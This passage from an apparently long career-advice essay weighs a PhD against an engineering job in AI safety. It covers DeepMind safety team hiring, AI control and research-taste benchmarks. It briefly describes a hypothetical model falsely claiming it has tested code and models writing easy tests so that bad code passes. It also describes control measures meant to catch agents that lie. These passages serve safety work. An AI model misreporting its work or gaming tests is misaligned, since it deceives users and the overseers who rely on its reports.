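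Someone who learns to lead good projects could easily be 50% more useful than someone who doesn't, but the job might also teach Maya to lead. If the nonprofit gives her a good mentor and some choice of projects, the PhD probably won't add enough. If her only job offer is from an ordinary software company, the PhD would be the better choice even on the short forecast, because her first three years at the company would do nothing directly for safety.

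The sharp cut-off in 2030 is also unrealistic. Shah expects the first automated AI researchers to be expensive and inefficient, according to Wiblin's summary of their latest interview. That implies years rather than months between the first automation and an explosion in AI progress. Researchers might still be useful during those years, although their work could be very different from what a PhD student trains for in 2027.

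Maya doesn't have to stay for five years either. By 2030 she would have three years of machine-learning research behind her, which Google accepts as experience for the engineering job. In August 2026, Google was advertising that job in the United States at $174,000 to $253,000 a year plus equity, so she might want to leave early. Moving from engineering to a PhD is harder. Rogers-Smith points out that research experience helps more with applications for engineering jobs than engineering experience does with PhD applications, which depend mostly on publications and references. He thought an applicant in 2022 needed roughly one first-author workshop paper and roughly third authorship of a major conference paper for a decent chance at a top-20 programme.

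So if Maya can't decide, she should spend her last year at university doing research, apply for both, and compare the two people who would supervise her. Nanda suggests talking privately to an adviser's current students, or to people on the team, and asking how much time the supervisor spends with them and what they would change. He warns that the most famous advisers are often the worst because they are busy. He advises against choosing an adviser whose students say bad things, even if the adviser has a great reputation.

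## Which skills the team needs most, and why that changed

Maya also has to guess which skills Shah's team will be short of when she applies. She could easily guess wrong, because the team's needs have changed several times since 2018.

### From PhDs to project leads

In his 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Jan Leike said that DeepMind's safety team was most short of people who had a machine-learning PhD or equivalent experience and were excited about working on safety. He thought technical AI safety as a whole lacked people much more than it lacked money.

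Research engineers did much of the scientists' implementation work, which gave the scientists more time for conceptual questions. So when judging who might become a good scientist, Leike put more weight on whether someone gets obsessed with questions that nobody can answer yet, and whether they can explain new ideas clearly, than on how fast they code. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had suggested that people find out whether they suit research by quickly implementing the models in recent papers.

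By 2022, the mix of skills each team needed depended on the size of its projects, which Shah and Irving described in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*. The Alignment Team had many small projects, so it needed plenty of people who could think of a project and argue for it. On the Scalable Alignment Team, a small group with one good idea could keep many engineers busy for months, so skill with big, fast programs counted for more.

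A year later, in an interview with Wiblin and Harris, Shah answered Wiblin's question about whether a lab could usefully put thousands of people onto safety work. He said that many people could search for inputs that make a model misbehave, or rate its answers. Research on new methods was much harder to expand, because each project needed someone with good ideas and research taste who could organise a group and keep it going when the plan changed. The bottleneck was people who could lead projects or build a team, and he thought DeepMind would be "extremely excited" to hire them. If one lead can direct five contributors, hiring the lead makes it worth hiring the other five.

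### Why ideas stopped being the hard part

In February 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its first batch of hiring would focus more on engineers and that it expected a more even split later in the year. Shah didn't explain the order. Part of the reason may be that one of the groups hiring was a small engineering team that builds and maintains tools for the other researchers.

In his December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said his team had plenty of ideas and knew what it needed to do, but putting the ideas into practice was harder. For the past year or two, it had increasingly wanted "people who just want to do the obvious thing and land it", meaning get it into the working product. It had less need for people who want to find the best possible method and write a paper about it. This meant more software engineering and less machine-learning research.

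Shah's explanation starts with Google's need to produce a single Gemini model that meets perhaps 100 requirements at once, including following instructions, being safe, speaking many languages and answering quickly. Changing the training to improve one of these often makes others worse unexpectedly. If a change had an independent 2% chance of harming each of the 100 requirements, there would be only about a 13% chance that it harmed none of them.

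In a hypothetical example of this work, researchers notice that Gemini sometimes tells users it has tested a program when it hasn't. They write 5,000 training examples in which the model tells users what it didn't test, and the false claims fall from 10% of coding tasks to 3%.

Then they check the other requirements. The model now adds warnings when the user asked for only code, so it follows instructions less well. It has learned that it can leave a program untested if it discloses this, so it tests less and its programs have more bugs. All the new examples were in English, and the model has started switching to English halfway through conversations in Korean. Its answers are also longer, which makes them slower and more expensive.

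The researchers add examples in other languages, examples with short answers, and examples where the model runs the tests whenever it can. This repairs most of the damage, but false claims go back up to 5%. Meanwhile, another team has changed a different part of the training, so the researchers have to check everything again.

They could instead build a filter outside the model that compares its claims with a record of what it ran. Shah says such filters are much easier to update than the model, but they can't fix every problem. A check that has to finish before the user sees the answer also delays the response, which he considers a major drawback.

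The idea in this example took perhaps an afternoon. Nearly all the rest of the time went on finding side effects, tracing them to particular examples and getting other teams to accept the result. Shah would welcome some of this work from outsiders. He said he would find a training dataset "fairly compelling" if its makers showed that it improved one measure by a decent amount without harming three others it might obviously have harmed. An applicant could do a small version of this with an openly available model.

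Software engineering matters even more for AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do if it were misaligned. Shah wants AI agents inside the company to have separate identities from the employees they work for. An agent would start with few permissions and have to justify each extra one, so that people could later check whether it had lied. Shah expects building all this into Google's existing systems to be harder than building the program that monitors the agent's reasoning, which he sees as a fairly standard machine-learning problem.

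Shah is talking about the near future when he says the team knows what to do. His team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. In the same interview, he says it would be "sheer hubris" to think anyone had already identified every problem that superintelligence could bring. So ideas may be plentiful for the next few models but still scarce for later ones.

### Roofshots and the value of more staff

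Shah had already explained the strategy behind this in the February 2025 hiring post. He prefers "roofshots", achievable projects that improve safety significantly, to "moonshots", which depend on a breakthrough. He thinks a steady run of roofshots will achieve more than a moonshot, and sooner, because most fields seem to make impressive progress this way.

The post lists six things Shah hoped the team would do by the end of 2025, and he guessed that it would succeed at four or five. A three-quarters success rate would give 4.5 successes on average. A moonshot that took as much effort as all six and had a 10% chance of working would have to be worth 45 successful roofshots to match them. Shah doesn't do this calculation, and the result depends on the assumed 10%, but it shows why he would need a lot of persuading to choose a moonshot.

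A roofshot can still be real research. Shah counts both debate and MONA as roofshots. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. MONA is a training method that rewards each of a model's actions according to how promising an overseer thinks it is, regardless of what happens later. This removes the model's incentive to write easy tests early on so that bad code can pass them afterwards. Shah also thinks it's important to foresee which simple work the team will need, and doing so takes judgement.

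His preference depends on AI improving fairly gradually, so that methods developed on today's models remain useful for the next ones. The team's demand for engineers therefore depends partly on that forecast. As he told Wiblin in 2023, some researchers instead expect a sharp transition after which those methods stop working. If they're right, no number of roofshots will be enough, and the team should look for people who might find a completely new approach.

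In the February 2025 post, Shah also wrote that none of the team's projects were short of computing power and that people were by far its biggest bottleneck. For increases of up to 25%, he expected a given percentage increase in staff to have about ten times the impact of the same percentage increase in computing power. On a hypothetical team of 50, adding one person (a 2% increase) would therefore have roughly the same impact as adding 20% more computing power. He warned that with faster growth an extra person could do more harm than good.

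The estimate implies that an extra pound does ten times as much good when spent on staff only if the team spends equal amounts on staff and compute. If it spent ten times as much on staff, an extra pound would do the same good either way. The estimate also covers staff in general, so it gives no reason to prefer engineers to scientists.

It may also be out of date. An engineer who runs many coding agents at once needs much more compute than one who writes code by hand, so extra compute is probably worth more to the team now than in early 2025.

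### No single type in July 2026

When Farquhar and Shah advertised again in July 2026, they wrote that there was "no one 'type'" they were looking for, though even researchers had to be fairly skilled engineers. In the arrangement Leike described, by contrast, a scientist could leave most of the implementation to someone else.

The team requires researchers to be able to work in a large codebase because it expects to spend a growing share of its effort on putting its research into practice. It also expects Google to depend on its control measures for safety in the near future. A researcher without this skill would be able to help with less and less of this work.

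But they also plan research where the next step is much less clear. Most of their control work so far has relied on reading the reasoning that models write down, and they think they have done much of the easy work there. They now want to prepare for models whose reasoning people can't read. They also intend to keep working on ways to supervise very powerful systems. Calling everyone a "member of technical staff" suits a team with both kinds of work, since the same person might build a monitor one year and research what could replace it the next.

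### Is engineering now scarcer than taste?

A team may hire mostly engineers because it has more engineering jobs to fill, so its hiring doesn't show that good engineers are now harder to find than people with good research taste. For example, a team might have 80 strong applicants for eight engineering jobs but only three for two lead jobs. It would hire four times as many engineers, even though leads were much harder to find.

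If the team has ten good projects waiting and nobody free to build them, its most valuable next hire is another engineer, even if engineers are easy to find. Another lead would be more valuable if the team's engineers are working on mediocre projects because nobody has better ones.

When Wiblin asked in December 2025 which roles were hardest to fill, Shah described what the team needed more of than it had one or two years earlier. His answer is good evidence that engineering became more valuable to the team, but it doesn't show that engineering became more valuable than research taste, because he never compared the two directly. He added that the team still cared about conceptual ability and research taste, including in implementation work. For example, someone who builds an evaluation to test a safety measure then has to avoid adjusting the measure so that it passes only that evaluation.

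In the hypothetical Gemini example, the researchers could have reduced false claims to zero by training the model never to mention testing. An engineer with poor taste might report this as a success.

Neither the interview nor the hiring posts give the number of engineers and scientists the team has hired, or the number of good applicants for each job. Shah mentioned two openings in the interview, both for engineers, but two jobs are too few to show a pattern. One was on his own team, running tests for dangerous capabilities, and the other was on Google DeepMind's security team, working on control. The number of applications wouldn't help much either, because Shah says AI-assisted applications have flooded the team.

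Other employers' answers suggest that research taste is still very hard to find. MATS Research, which runs the mentoring programme where Nanda supervises, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It describes research taste as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill in technical work. Employers also wanted people who could navigate large production codebases, so engineering skill was scarce too.

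The interviewees at leading AI companies described research and implementation as separate tracks. Implementation usually needs senior software engineers, and companies rely heavily on existing staff because those employees already know their systems. If Google does the same, its need for implementation could grow a lot without creating many jobs for outsiders. But Shah's team advertises engineering jobs publicly, so the pattern applies to it only in part.

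MATS also asked what kind of researcher employers wanted. It uses "Iterators" for people who quickly run experiments on an established research agenda, "Connectors" for those who create new approaches, and "Amplifiers" for those who manage projects and help other researchers. In MATS's earlier survey, published in May 2024, the safety teams at the largest AI companies wanted Iterators more than Amplifiers. Employers still strongly preferred Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more everyday experiments.

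These are impressions from a small number of interviews across the whole field, and MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. MATS also trains researchers, so it may be quick to notice a shortage of the skills it teaches. Still, its interviewees and Shah could easily both be right, since his team could most need more engineering even though good taste remains harder to find.

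### What AI does to both skills

Shah's team wants more engineering even as AI learns to write code, which can make sense because coding is only part of an engineer's work. Suppose a safety change takes ten weeks, with four spent writing code and six spent designing tests, finding side effects and working with other teams. If a coding agent makes the writing five times faster, those four weeks shrink to less than one, but the project still takes nearly seven. The engineer spends six of those weeks on work the agent didn't speed up.

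This fits Farquhar and Shah's emphasis on how productive someone is with strong coding agents. Employers told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of these tools than junior engineers do. Senior engineers notice when an agent has designed a program badly, while junior engineers often accept the bad design and have to rewrite the program later. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. This is a concern for Maya, since the engineering job she is considering is junior.

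AI is also getting better at part of what researchers call taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments. They gave each model a fixed research problem and let it decide what to try. The same coding agent wrote and ran every experiment, so a model couldn't do better just by being good at programming. Each model could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever ran out first.

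Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for the eight tasks and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each. They measured how much computing the experts and models needed to reach a given score. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. If an expert needed 20 chip-hours to reach a score, the model would need about nine. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model could need anywhere from under five chip-hours to about 17.

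On this measure, the best models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in the models' final scores, so the recent gain is mostly that models need less computing to reach a good result.

This matters for Shah's argument about automation. He told Wiblin that an AI that only writes excellent code would be a better tool, like a microscope, because coding is a minority of machine-learning research and the tool wouldn't generate ideas about the rest. A large part of the rest is choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. An engineer who hopes to stay useful by picking the next experiment well may have less time than Shah's comparison suggests.

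But every TasteVal problem came with a score, and the experts and models didn't have to decide whether it was worth solving. Safety researchers often have to decide that without a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing this by showing models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which was better. It used experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers, keeping only those they felt strongly about. Human researchers agreed with these answers an estimated 77% of the time, and Anthropic's Fable 5 model 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually get between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 did barely better than chance.

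Baig and colleagues published this in August 2026, and newer models may do better. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its makers was unsure whether training a model to do well on one such benchmark would improve its judgement on others. They thought models would already be much stronger if this were easy.

For now, choosing which safety problem to work on seems harder to automate than choosing experiments once someone has set the problem. But a test that scores models on agreement with experienced researchers doesn't show whether their choices are right. Shah's team thought its grokking project was worth doing, so a model that rejected it would have lost marks for disagreeing. A better test would compare people's and models' choices with how useful the projects turned out to be several years later.
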